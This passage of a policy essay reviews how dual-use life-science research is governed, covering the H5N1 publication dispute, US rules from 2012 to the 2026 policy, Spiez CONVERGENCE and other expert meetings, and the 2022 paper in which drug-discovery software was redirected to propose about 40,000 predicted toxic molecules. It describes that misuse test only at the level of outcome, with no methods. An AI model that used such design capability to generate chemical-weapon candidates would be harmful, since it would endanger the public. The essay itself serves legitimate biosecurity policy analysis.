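- If a federal agency kept the full versions, the Freedom of Information Act might oblige it to give them to anybody who asked. Classifying the papers would have solved that but would also have shut out most of the foreign scientists who were supposed to read them.
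- Somebody had to decide who qualified. The candidates included flu laboratories, vaccine makers and health ministries in many countries, and a secret with that many holders would probably leak.
- Countries with outbreaks had a claim of their own. Indonesia had stopped sharing virus samples in 2007, complaining that poor countries supplied the viruses and then couldn't afford the vaccines. Governments had reached an agreement on sharing only in 2011, and withholding results from the countries that supplied the samples would have put it under strain.

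The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva in February 2012, most of them with a background in influenza research or public health. They concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing redacted versions quickly. They also wanted the pause to continue. Critics pointed out that the group included many flu researchers but few security specialists.

NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to review the revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's.

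The board gave several reasons for changing its mind. The revised papers were clearer, and Fouchier's clarified that his virus was less deadly to the test animals when spread through the air than early reports had suggested. Board members now thought the data would not immediately enable misuse. They had heard more evidence that the findings could help people who monitor wild viruses, and had received a confidential briefing on the risks. The government had also just issued a new policy for catching such research earlier. The option the board had preferred in December, giving the details only to selected readers, wasn't available.

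One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted, with speakers who had an interest in publication. His complaint is hard for outsiders to assess, particularly since part of the evidence was confidential. But the split vote suggests the Fouchier paper was still a close decision after the revisions.

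*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods. Fouchier first had to obtain an export licence, which he did under protest, because the Dutch government treated sending his manuscript to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether researchers need a licence to publish such work.

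Biology's most thorough publication review up to then delayed two papers by about half a year and ended with the full publication of both. In December the board had advised a middle course between full publication and silence. That course failed for administrative reasons, so the outcome doesn't by itself show that the advice was wrong. People who want limited distribution to be a real option have to arrange the vetting, the legal basis and the storage before a hazardous manuscript arrives, because editors and authors won't wait indefinitely while officials design a system.

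The dispute also made the result famous, which was a large attention hazard in Bostrom's terms. The reviewers could hardly avoid this once newspapers had reported the Malta talk.

Restraint also had drawbacks. Gronvall told the National Academies workshop that scientists know less than they should about the H5N1 now circulating in birds and cows because research on it has been so hard to do. She was speaking of barriers in general, and no one has measured how much of the gap comes from security rules, but a reviewer who looks only at misuse will miss drawbacks of this kind.

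### US policy from 2012 to 2024

American officials concluded that review has to begin long before a manuscript reaches a journal. The policy of March 2012 therefore required federal agencies to search the research they were already funding for projects of concern. A project qualified if it involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, and might produce any of seven listed effects. A companion policy in 2014 made universities responsible for finding such projects and planning how to reduce the risk, including how to communicate the results.

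H5N1 research became subject to extra rules. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released two policy documents on work with dangerous pathogens in February 2013, a month after the researchers ended their pause. In 2014, federal laboratories had a series of embarrassing accidents with anthrax and other agents, and the White House stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The halt lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a special review for research expected to create or enhance potential pandemic pathogens. Only a handful of projects went through that review in the following years.

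Covid-19 renewed debate about these reviews, and in May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) merged the two systems into one policy on DURC and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy required special review for more studies than before but was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). It divided research into two categories, one covering a much longer list of agents than before. The other required stricter review and covered work that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic, whatever organism the researchers started with.

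Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had criticised the government's policy for years, gave the new one an A minus in the *New York Times* (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He marked it down because the public would learn little about the projects under review. Gronvall thought its success would depend on how health officials interpreted it.

The 2024 policy was also the first US policy on dual-use biology to ask for the review of models as possible hazards in their own right. According to Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, it encouraged institutions to review models and computational methods that could directly enable the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. Institutions would weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks. This review was voluntary, with no penalty for laboratories that ignored it,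 whereas a laboratory that skipped the mandatory review of a wet-lab experiment could lose its funding.

### Executive Order 14292 and the policy of July 2026

Institutions had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly meaning experiments that make an agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and could have serious consequences for society.

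The order did not rescind the 2024 policy. Section 4(a) of its text, in the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), instructs the director of OSTP to "revise or replace" the policy within 120 days. The National Academies proceedings call the policy "now rescinded", and other writers have repeated this mistake. It is an easy one to make, because NIH then stopped putting the policy into effect, although the policy formally remained and NIH is the main funder of biomedical research. On 7 May NIH rescinded its own notice on how grant holders should follow the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

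NIH also refused new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. A later notice, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, ended support for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspended it everywhere else until the new policy was in place. Scientists had trouble working out which projects this covered. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts thought the order's wording was vague and broad enough to stop fairly safe studies with large benefits. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

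The 120 days ran out in early September 2025. OSTP approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and the White House released it eight days later. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) formally ended the 2024 policy by explicitly replacing it. It also replaced the oversight described in the documents of 2012, 2014 and 2017.

The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also bans funding for life-science research that involves countries or institutions on a list of concern. For work that only might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, a proposal goes through several steps:

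1. The lead researcher decides whether the project could meet the definition and attests to this in writing.
2. If it could, a review group at the institution, with at least five qualified members, joins the researcher in an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If a federal agency is considering the project for funding, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work from crossing the line.
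4. A single national review body examines the plan and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.

Researchers who stray into restricted work by accident must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and its eligibility for life-science grants for up to five years. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose authors attested that there was nothing to review. Earlier US policies relied heavily on researchers to recognise their own hazardous work, and the audits are the first serious attempt to check whether they do.

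The policy is much milder on publishing. Journals "should consider" procedures for reviewing manuscripts on potentially dangerous work, and editors could review these more strictly than in ordinary peer review. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took and any conditions their funder set. A researcher's plan may include warning a journal before submitting. But the definition of harmful consequences includes information hazards, so reviewers can now consider the danger of the eventual paper when deciding whether the work should start.

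The policy covers AI in one paragraph. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models and using them to design novel biological agents, unless the research involves a listed foreign entity. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent and the result would meet one of the definitions. OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. The policy has no equivalent of the voluntary provision of 2024, so the government no longer recommends that universities review models under it. This fits the view that a computational design is only a hypothesis, but it does not address models that other people can download and use in a laboratory elsewhere.

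By December 2026 the replacement had been issued but was only partly in effect. It gives two different deadlines for agencies to issue their guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 days in another, which fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still told institutions to watch for agency guidance. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, projects that scientists or officials had already flagged as potentially dangerous would remain on hold until NIH set its own requirements. That suspension began as a temporary measure in 2025 and had lasted well over a year. The order's other main instruction, on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, was further along. NIH issued guidance on 13 November, and grant holders must buy from compliant suppliers by July 2027.

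Officials and scientists disagree about how clear the new rules are. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, calls them "a single, clear standard" in its summary *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, and adds that they aren't meant to impede publishing. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, said that the ways agencies could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in a news story excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists as *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) objected that the categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the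 government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

### The WHO, Britain and chemistry

American rules have had so much influence partly because American agencies fund so much biology. Other bodies have mostly issued advice. In September 2022 the WHO published a global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It covers laboratory accidents, theft and deliberate misuse together, and gives governments principles and practical tools for building their own systems. Funders, publishers and scientists all have roles in it, from planning a project to releasing its results. Countries can ignore the framework, and it contains no procedure for ruling on a manuscript. It mainly helps countries that have no rules and would otherwise have to start from nothing or copy the American ones.

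UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder in Britain, issued a statement in 2025 that names AI among the technologies that could create a risk of misuse in research on pathogens and toxins. Hanke and colleagues report that the statement relies on researchers and their institutions to govern themselves, by seeking independent advice and making sure that the expected benefits "significantly outweigh the risks". A project with only slightly more benefit than risk would fail this test. UKRI's funding terms also require attention to misuse, but Hanke and colleagues found no public account of how UKRI applies them.

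Chemists have nothing like NSABB. Their best-known text on the subject, the Hague Ethical Guidelines, came out of two meetings in 2015 at which chemists from more than 20 countries worked with the OPCW. That year was the centenary of the first large gas attack of the First World War, and sarin had been used in Syria two years earlier. Under the guidelines, chemists should use their knowledge to benefit people and the environment, teach students about misuse, and make sure that those they supervise don't work on weapons. The guidelines also encourage the exchange of information for peaceful purposes. They describe the right attitudes for a chemist deciding whether to publish a particular result, but they include no threshold for withholding it and no committee to review it.

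The difference has a historical explanation. Industry was producing chemical weapons long before the treaty banned them, and states put their effort into inspecting factories and tracking materials. No chemistry paper had caused a dispute as large as the one over H5N1 research, so chemists had never needed a procedure for handling such a dispute.

### Where lists fail

A rule based on a list of organisms is easy to follow and audit, because researchers and auditors only have to check whether an organism is on the list. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* and consider lists useful for controlling who may possess or export a whole organism. But they argue that lists work badly for judging research, because modern biology uses parts of one organism to give another a new trait, so the hazard may not belong to any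 listed species. Lists also make people complacent about dangers that aren't on them.

Lists of hazardous agents can leave out important cases. The mouse virus of 2001 mattered because of what it suggested about related viruses, but it was harmless to people and would not have been among the 15 agents in the 2012 policy. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals for inspectors to monitor, but the family of nerve agents used in the Salisbury poisoning of 2018 was added only in 2020. This left a gap in monitoring, although using those agents as a weapon was already illegal because the treaty's ban depends on a chemical's intended purpose.

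Models that can design new proteins or genomes make this worse. A list of named organisms can't include a design that has never existed, or the model itself, which isn't an organism. Pannu and colleagues propose that evaluators assess what a model enables someone to do, starting with anything that could lead to a pandemic.

Judging work by its possible effects also has a weakness, which the reception of the 2026 policy has exposed. Two careful scientists can disagree about whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome, and a university that fears losing its grants will tend to stop anything doubtful. The policy is presented as a shift from lists to risk, but it still lists seven outcomes, which are nearly the same as those of 2012. It dropped the list of organisms that limited their scope, so researchers no longer have a quick way to find out that a project is exempt. A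 workable rule probably needs a list of clear cases that always go to review, a broader test for the rest, and published decisions so that people can learn where the line is. Apart from the published decisions, the 2024 policy came closer to that design than its successor, but nobody had the chance to see whether it worked.

The full effect of this review is hard to measure, because nobody can count the experiments that researchers dropped or the details they left out before anyone asked. The clearest success is in safety, where biosafety committees have been routine for decades. The publishing norms have produced far fewer visible results. Editors now know that they may refuse a hazardous paper, and authors expect questions, but the one time NSABB asked for redaction, the papers were published in full. No publicly known attack has drawn on them, which is somewhat reassuring, but that could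 be due to luck rather than a sound decision to publish.

The reviews also cover only some of the people who do hazardous work. According to the Congressional Research Service, no single comprehensive US law governs laboratory safety and security, and federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, apart from the rules on possessing certain listed agents. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that take federal money are asked to report potentially dangerous projects even when someone else funds them. Companies that take no federal money are only encouraged to set up equivalent oversight, though failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal funding.

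## The Spiez Laboratory's conferences and other expert meetings

Since 2014, Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory has invited scientists to discuss with arms-control specialists how someone could misuse their work. Several international bodies have also held meetings on AI and weapons since 2023. American rules on dual-use research apply mostly to people who take federal money, but anyone can be invited to these meetings, including company scientists and researchers in countries that have no such rules. The meetings have no power over what scientists publish, so their value depends on what the participants learn and what they do afterwards.

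### The laboratory

The Spiez Laboratory is Switzerland's institute for nuclear, biological and chemical protection and is part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection. It also belongs to the OPCW's network of laboratories, according to Swissinfo. These laboratories analyse samples for the OPCW, for example after a suspected chemical attack.

The Spiez Laboratory's arms-control staff spend much of their time giving advice. According to the laboratory's *NBC arms control*, they support Swiss delegations in disarmament and export-control negotiations, collect the declarations that Swiss chemical companies must make under the CWC, help those companies with OPCW inspections, and prepare Switzerland's annual report to the other BWC members. To do this well, they need to know which new technologies matter for weapons. They know a lot about existing weapons, but universities and companies develop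 most new methods in chemistry and biology.

The BWC has no equivalent of the OPCW's standing Scientific Advisory Board, which the CWC calls for, and this gives a small state another reason to organise such meetings. The BWC's review conferences, held roughly every five years, should still take new science into account. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) notes that there were many proposals for a regular review but no consensus on any of them. Until the members agree, reviewing new science is left to governments that volunteer.

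Scientists in Switzerland also seemed to need prompting to think about misuse. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a project that held discussions with Swiss life scientists. It reports that only one of the more than 30 academic institutes represented had specific guidelines for responsible behaviour. Most participants thought the risk of someone misusing biological material was very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. After the project ended, the Spiez Laboratory issued a code of conduct on dual use for its own employees. According to the article, it was the only Swiss public institution doing life-science research known to have one.

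### How a CONVERGENCE conference works

The laboratory held its first Spiez CONVERGENCE conference in October 2014. The name refers to the increasing overlap between chemistry and biology. Chemists build DNA and other biological molecules, and manufacturers use enzymes and living cells to make chemicals. The treaties banning chemical and biological weapons developed separately, with different rules and often different officials, so a technology that belongs to both fields may get too little attention under either treaty.

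The laboratory organises the series with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, a technical university, with support from the Swiss foreign and defence ministries. Further editions followed in 2016, 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2024. The conference is evidently held every two years, with one edition delayed from 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the dates the laboratory lists, the main programme has usually lasted three or four days, with extra days beforehand in 2021 and 2022.

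The organisers choose topics and speakers based on whether the research could affect the treaties. Speakers come from universities, start-ups and multinational companies. A typical speaker has never worked on weapons and describes a new technique in a field such as genome editing or automated chemistry. The other participants include government officials who work on chemical and biological weapons.

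The discussion then turns to what the technique could mean for the treaties, and Brackmann and colleagues report that speakers face the question "What harm could your research do?" Many hadn't considered it before, because they approached their projects with good results in mind. Speakers often start thinking about misuse as soon as they receive the invitation. Brackmann and colleagues, who all worked for the two institutions that run the series, conclude that scientists' intentions are often less of a problem than their lack of awareness. They give no figures, so this is the organisers' impression, but it agrees with what the Swiss life scientists said about their own institutes.

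A mixed audience can also calm people down. In *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2016*, their summary of the second conference, Schmidt and Mogl warn against hype and call for proportionate policy responses. They judged that gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, were probably modestly relevant to weapons, even though American officials had put gene editing on a list of threats.

The organisers return to the same subjects over several conferences, which helps them check whether earlier fears were justified. The clearest example is 3D printing, which specialists worried would let people avoid export controls by making restricted equipment themselves. In 2018, participants heard that only industrial machines run by skilled professionals could produce parts of the necessary quality, and that consumers were unlikely to get such machines soon. In 2022, Brackmann and colleagues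 wrote that the technology had not developed as feared.

The laboratory publishes a report after each conference, and the first five were 41 to 48 pages long. For the 2016 edition, all three rapporteurs (the people who record the discussion) and three of the four session chairs, including a British Foreign Office official, came from outside the laboratory. The laboratory is responsible for the text, which does not represent an official Swiss position. This makes it easier for officials to speculate, since nobody can treat the report as government policy.

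The laboratory's summaries of the 2016 and 2018 conferences describe how mature each technology was, what still limited it and which parts of the treaties it might affect. They don't attribute views to individuals or indicate how many participants agreed. They also don't advise on whether to publish particular results, so an author with a hazardous manuscript could learn from them what worries arms-control specialists but would still have to decide alone.

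### AI at the conferences

AI was not a main topic at first. The 2014 programme had two clusters, one on using chemistry to make biological products and biology to make chemical ones, and one on "enabling technologies". The 2016 list of topics included big data, 3D printing, DNA as a storage medium and tacit knowledge, but not AI. On data, the participants were interested in whether it was reliable and whether scientists could get from reading it to understanding it.

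By 2018 AI had its own entry under bioinformatics and big data. In *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018*, Mogl and Schmidt (2018) described it as a way to make sense of vast amounts of data. It could predict how well chemical reactions would perform and suggest structures with improved properties, though it needed large datasets and a lot of computing power. They wrote that "reliable safeguards need to be found and implemented", but didn't say what these might be or who should find them.

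Mogl and Schmidt's broader observation about policy has held up better. They wrote that since 2014 the discussions had moved from materials and equipment to information, automation and remote manufacturing. Unlike a machine, a dataset or a set of instructions can cross a border without a shipment for customs officers to stop. They expected access to data and such "intangible transfers" to matter more to regulators. The Dutch government had already faced this problem when it required an export licence for the H5N1 manuscript.

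The pandemic later gave an example of what people can do with information alone. Brackmann and colleagues recall that drug companies began work on vaccines soon after scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, and that a Swiss laboratory used the same data to recreate the virus for research. Both groups benefited from immediate publication. Brackmann and colleagues ask how governments could prevent misuse of the ability to recreate a virus from its sequence without obstructing the benefits, but they offer no complete answer.

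At the 2021 conference, a speaker from a drug-discovery company reported that its software could also propose toxic chemicals, a result that became widely known the following year. The 2018 programme had covered AI in more general terms, as a promising tool that needed safeguards. The speaker in 2021 came from industry, where neither the American funding rules nor a university committee would necessarily have applied.

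Fernando Arias, then director-general of the OPCW, opened the fifth conference in September 2022 and visited the laboratory afterwards. Brackmann and colleagues published their article that same month, with a section on computers that predict new chemical weapons. They called the 2021 finding a wake-up call but said it should be seen in context. They noted, for example, that a newly designed chemical would still be a chemical weapon under the CWC if someone used it as one. They also described AI as mature enough to influence a wide range of sciences, a much stronger claim than any in the 2018 summary.

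The sixth conference took place in 2024. On a page published in March 2026, the Spiez Laboratory still describes the series as a forum on the convergence of different disciplines and does not single out AI. This broad scope seems sensible for an arms-control body. A model that suggests molecules matters more to the treaties when an automated laboratory can make them, and a conference devoted only to AI might overlook the automation.

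A seventh edition would have been due in autumn 2026 if the conference had kept to its two-year schedule, but it is unclear whether one took place. The laboratory's March page did not announce it, and no announcement or report had turned up by early December. The organisers may have postponed it, as they apparently did in 2020, or held it without much publicity.

### How the findings reach governments

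The BWC, the CWC and the export-control regimes have no procedure for receiving a CONVERGENCE report. Governments learn what the participants say mainly from the laboratory's staff. Mogl and Schmidt presented the findings of the 2018 conference to diplomats about two months later, in November, at a "Science for Diplomats" session during the CWC's fourth review conference.

Staff who run the conferences also work on the treaties for the rest of the year. Cédric Invernizzi, who helped organise the 2016 edition, is the laboratory's overall contact for arms control, and Beat Schmidt, another organiser, is its contact for chemical weapons. Colleagues who work on biology take part in the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological goods. If a conference persuades them that a new kind of equipment or software deserves attention,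 they can propose it to the group. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Chemical weapons* lists the conferences among Switzerland's contributions to the CWC, along with training for foreign instructors and protective equipment for countries that suffer an attack.

This is a good route for advice on treaties and export lists. Most of the developments that participants discussed in 2016 affected how governments carry out the treaties, such as which production technologies inspectors need to understand, and seldom affected what the treaties forbid. The route is poorly suited to advice on publication, because neither the treaties nor the Australia Group governs what journals print. For that, the laboratory relies on the scientists who attended. It went further with the 2021 finding, when Invernizzi became a co-author of the paper.

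### A trial advisory body in Trieste

The BWC's members have considered creating a permanent scientific advisory body of their own, which would do the work that the Swiss conferences do every two years. The InterAcademy Partnership, working with the US National Academies, tested the idea with AI as the topic. In the design they tested, a large group open to experts from every member state would first discuss a topic, and a smaller group would then study it in depth. The organisers simulated the first stage online in November 2023 and the second in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024.

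The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the second meeting. The meeting had 38 participants from 32 countries, plus 20 online observers, all of them invited. The organisers sought a mix of regions, specialities, ages and genders. Invernizzi was one of four vice-chairs and led the final discussion on what needed further study. After three briefings, the participants split into two groups that answered the same four questions about how AI could help or harm cooperation and security under the BWC.

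The participants agreed that AI for designing and making proteins was immediately relevant to the treaty and that a temporary group of experts should probably look at it more closely. They also wanted an introductory guide for diplomats on what AI tools can and can't do with biological data. The rest of the report mostly records a range of opinions. For instance, participants thought AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by spreading information, but also that it could widen the gap. The report explains that these views seem contradictory because the first discussion left out the expertise and other resources needed to use the tools.

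Participants had a similar range of views on openness. They made arguments for open data, so that others could check whether it was suitable for training a model, and for protecting sensitive data. They also heard that too much regulation could damage biosecurity, and that controlled access could keep useful tools from people in other countries. The exercise did not try to make recommendations, so participants did not have to say which concern should prevail. An actual advisory body would face that question as soon as a government asked it about a particular model.

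According to one comment, the BWC community finds AI hard to handle because it is not a component that inspectors can recognise as part of a weapon, as they fairly easily can with the parts of a bomb or missile. Combining AI with ordinary biology makes it even harder to tell what the research is for. Participants also worried that excitement about AI would draw attention away from older biological threats, which they considered more probable and which may be easier to carry out.

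Some of the technical content was soon outdated. The report lists models' inability to reason their way to research questions and hypotheses as a limitation, and correctly predicts that this would become less of a constraint. Models released in 2026 are far better at such reasoning. A report from a single meeting can't keep up with such changes, which is the best argument for the standing review that participants wanted.

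The InterAcademy Partnership concluded that an advisory body would be feasible and valuable, but it was judging its own exercise. The participants were experts who had come to make the meeting work, and the organisers credited much of its success to the networks that the InterAcademy Partnership and the National Academies could draw on as neutral convenors. The trial left out the hardest part of a permanent body, in which governments would have a say in who sits on it and which topics it takes up. It showed that 38 people from very different countries could agree on a factual text about AI in two days, at least when the text was not binding.

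### Public conferences and appeals

The OPCW chose a much more public format for its Global Conference on AI, which it held with the Moroccan government in Rabat from 22 to 24 October 2024. OPCW's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the conference programme, lists the speakers, moderators and rapporteurs. The donors included China, France, Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Britain. An American assistant secretary of state gave a keynote, a Russian diplomat sat on the panel about AI's challenges to the treaty, and a Google DeepMind employee moderated the opening technical session.

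Bringing those governments together in public had some value in itself in 2024, when relations between them were poor. The public setting probably also limited what people said. A diplomat on a published programme speaks for a government, and a company scientist would be unwise to describe an unreported hazard in front of several dozen delegations. The agenda was also broad, with sessions on peaceful uses of chemistry, safety in chemical plants, counter-terrorism and ways for the OPCW to use AI in its own work. One session dealt mainly with AI's challenges to carrying out the treaty, and two more covered governance and policy. None was specifically about publishing research, and the programme doesn't list any speaker as a journal editor. The National Academies workshop of April 2025, by contrast, was about publication and had editors on its panels.

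The OPCW promised to publish proceedings. Its scientific advisers later wrote the 2026 report on AI, which recommends partnerships with publishers and AI researchers. The Rabat conference may have contributed to that recommendation, but the advisers also had other sources, and nobody has shown how much the conference contributed.

Chemists have also tied meetings more closely to the CWC's reviews. In February 2012, before the CONVERGENCE series existed, experts met in Spiez to assess scientific developments for the treaty. *Impact of scientific developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention (IUPAC Technical Report)* (Smallwood, Trapp and colleagues, 2013) presents their discussions and conclusions. It was published in the journal of IUPAC, the international union that sets chemists' naming rules and standards. The CWC's third review conference took place in spring 2013. The OPCW and IUPAC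 held another workshop in June 2022, eleven months before the fifth. A report written for a review conference has a definite reader and a deadline, unlike one from the average expert meeting. Publication in a chemistry journal also helps it reach chemists who don't read treaty documents.

Some expert meetings aim to influence public opinion. In February 2025, scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, this time with biological weapons and AI on the agenda. Participants wrote public appeals, called "entreaties", including one on AI and biology. NTI's *A Call to Action* is about a similar statement from the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI set up to bring together specialists in AI and biosecurity. In the statement, the forum asks governments, companies, scientists and funders to protect biology against misuse.

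A signed appeal is easier to evaluate than an anonymous summary, since readers know who supports it and can ask the signatories later whether they kept to it. But a text that many people will sign can't go into much detail. NIH had turned the original Asilomar agreement into conditions on grants, but the 2025 appeal had no single funder that could do the same for AI. An author also can't use a general appeal to decide whether to post a dataset, whereas the later proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels would at least sort biological data by risk.

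### Meetings close to decision-makers

Other organisers plan their meetings around the people who can act on the advice. In June 2025, Canada's foreign ministry and Wilton Park, a conference centre of the British Foreign Office, held a three-day workshop for the Global Partnership, a G7-led group that pays for projects against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Canada held the group's presidency that year. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) reports that specialists in non-proliferation and counter-terrorism met technology companies and academics there. The Partnership could fund useful ideas from the workshop, such as a training course for laboratories.

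The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) holds events where diplomats are already meeting. In August 2026, a working group of BWC members met in Geneva for its ninth session. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the treaty's 2022 review conference had set up the group to examine seven topics, including scientific developments. UNIDIR and the BWC's small support unit held two dialogues alongside the session, on 20 and 21 August (UNIDIR, 2026).

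UNIDIR's *Designing a science and technology advisory mechanism for the BWC* (2026) drew on the experience of comparable advisory bodies elsewhere. In UNIDIR's more practical *Applied science and technology tools for prevention, risk assessment and biorisk governance* (2026), speakers demonstrated screening and risk-assessment platforms and tools that institutions can use to evaluate themselves. These are more useful to a university with a project that raises concerns than a general discussion of whether AI is dangerous.

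The dialogues belong to a longer series of technical briefings, which UNIDIR's *Technical briefs on emerging technologies and the BWC* describes as a joint project with the support unit. The online briefing on 5 February 2026, *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence*, covered the most advanced general-purpose models. Online briefings are easy to repeat, so they can follow AI more closely than a conference every two years. They are probably worse for frank discussion, since participants can't tell who is listening and can't raise awkward questions over dinner afterwards.

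Even with this access to the negotiators, progress has been slow. When the dialogues took place, two and a half years after the trial in Trieste, BWC members were still designing an advisory body. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a proposal that nearly everyone else supports, however good the expert advice behind it.

### What a meeting can change

The 2021 talk in Spiez is the best evidence that an invitation can change a scientist's thinking, because the team hadn't seriously considered misuse until the laboratory invited it. But the team answered the question about harm by running a test, which produced a new hazardous result that somebody then had to handle. Organisers can reduce the risk of creating new hazards by asking speakers to discuss misuse in general terms and to get advice before they test anything.

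The contacts made at these meetings may matter more than the formal discussions. A scientist who has met an arms-control specialist can phone them about a worrying result before writing the paper, when it is still easy to change. In the H5N1 case, the editors and authors needed a list of trusted people and a way to reach them, and officials could not produce either in time. A network of acquaintances is much quicker to set up than a legal system of limited access, though it cannot replace one.

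The network is also small. Ralf Trapp co-wrote the report on the 2012 workshop and chaired a session in Spiez in 2016, as did Mark Smith of Wilton Park. Jonathan Forman, an American science adviser, played the scientific adviser in Trieste and moderated a session in Rabat. Invernizzi helped run the CONVERGENCE series and the Trieste trial and co-wrote the drug-discovery paper. People who meet this often can carry ideas from one treaty to the other. They may also come to share assumptions, which would make agreement between two meetings weaker evidence than it looks.

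The Spiez organisers also invite speakers whose work they have already noticed. A student who posts a biological model online without thinking about misuse is much less likely to be there, as is a developer who dislikes the whole idea of restrictions. The participants in Trieste came from a wide range of countries, but 38 people can't also cover every relevant speciality. Organisers could leave some places for open applications, although they would then have to vet strangers before letting them hear sensitive discussions.

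Confidentiality helps people test half-formed ideas, but it protects less than many participants may assume. The Trieste meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule protects a speaker's reputation but doesn't keep the information secret. If a scientist described a hazardous method at such a meeting, everyone in the room would be free to pass it on. The H5N1 result had become public through a conference talk before any security reviewer saw the manuscripts.

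In June 2018 the security company Kaspersky reported that hackers had sent infected documents to organisations working on chemical and biological threats, one of which used the Spiez CONVERGENCE conference as bait. A conference's participant list and unpublished slides would be valuable to an intelligence service. Speakers should therefore bring only material they could accept seeing published, and should not bring methods or outputs.

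The conferences can't enforce their conclusions, even when everyone present is persuaded. A participant who becomes convinced at Spiez that a model is too dangerous to release can withhold it, but can't stop a competitor who wasn't invited from releasing a similar one. The conferences affect publication only through people who have power over it, such as authors, editors and managers who control a model's weights. Organisers who want to influence disclosure should therefore invite more editors and more people from preprint servers and AI companies, even if that leaves slightly fewer places for diplomats.

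The effects of these meetings are hard to trace. The summaries leave out names so that participants can speak frankly, which means readers can't see who changed their mind, and a scientist who drops a project after a conference seldom publishes that fact. The organisers' accounts are positive, as one would expect, and no study has compared scientists who attended with similar ones who didn't. Organisers could write to participants a year later and ask whether they had changed a project, left a detail out of a paper or consulted someone they met. The answers could stay anonymous, and even a rough count would be better evidence than the impressions available now.

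## The 2022 paper on drug-discovery AI and chemical weapons

The drug-discovery talk at the 2021 Spiez conference led to one of the best-known publications on AI and chemical weapons. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small private company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company received an invitation in 2020 to speak about how someone could misuse such software. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had never considered the question, although the company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. They decided to try using the software this way, and in under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The company did not make or test any of them.

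Ekins and Urbina then wrote a commentary with Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of the Spiez Laboratory. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in March 2022.

### Running the test and stopping

The decision to run the computation, which created the hazard, received the least scrutiny. In the published accounts, two colleagues have the idea and run it overnight, with no mention of anyone outside the company assessing it beforehand. No US research policy required such an assessment. NIH grants had helped pay for the company's software, but the US policy on dual-use research did not then cover computations about chemicals.

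The company could probably have made its point with less risk by using the software to generate molecules with some unwanted but harmless property, then explaining why the same would hold for toxicity. The talk would have been duller, and some officials might have doubted that inference. But an outside reviewer with an hour to think about it would have had a good chance of suggesting something similar.

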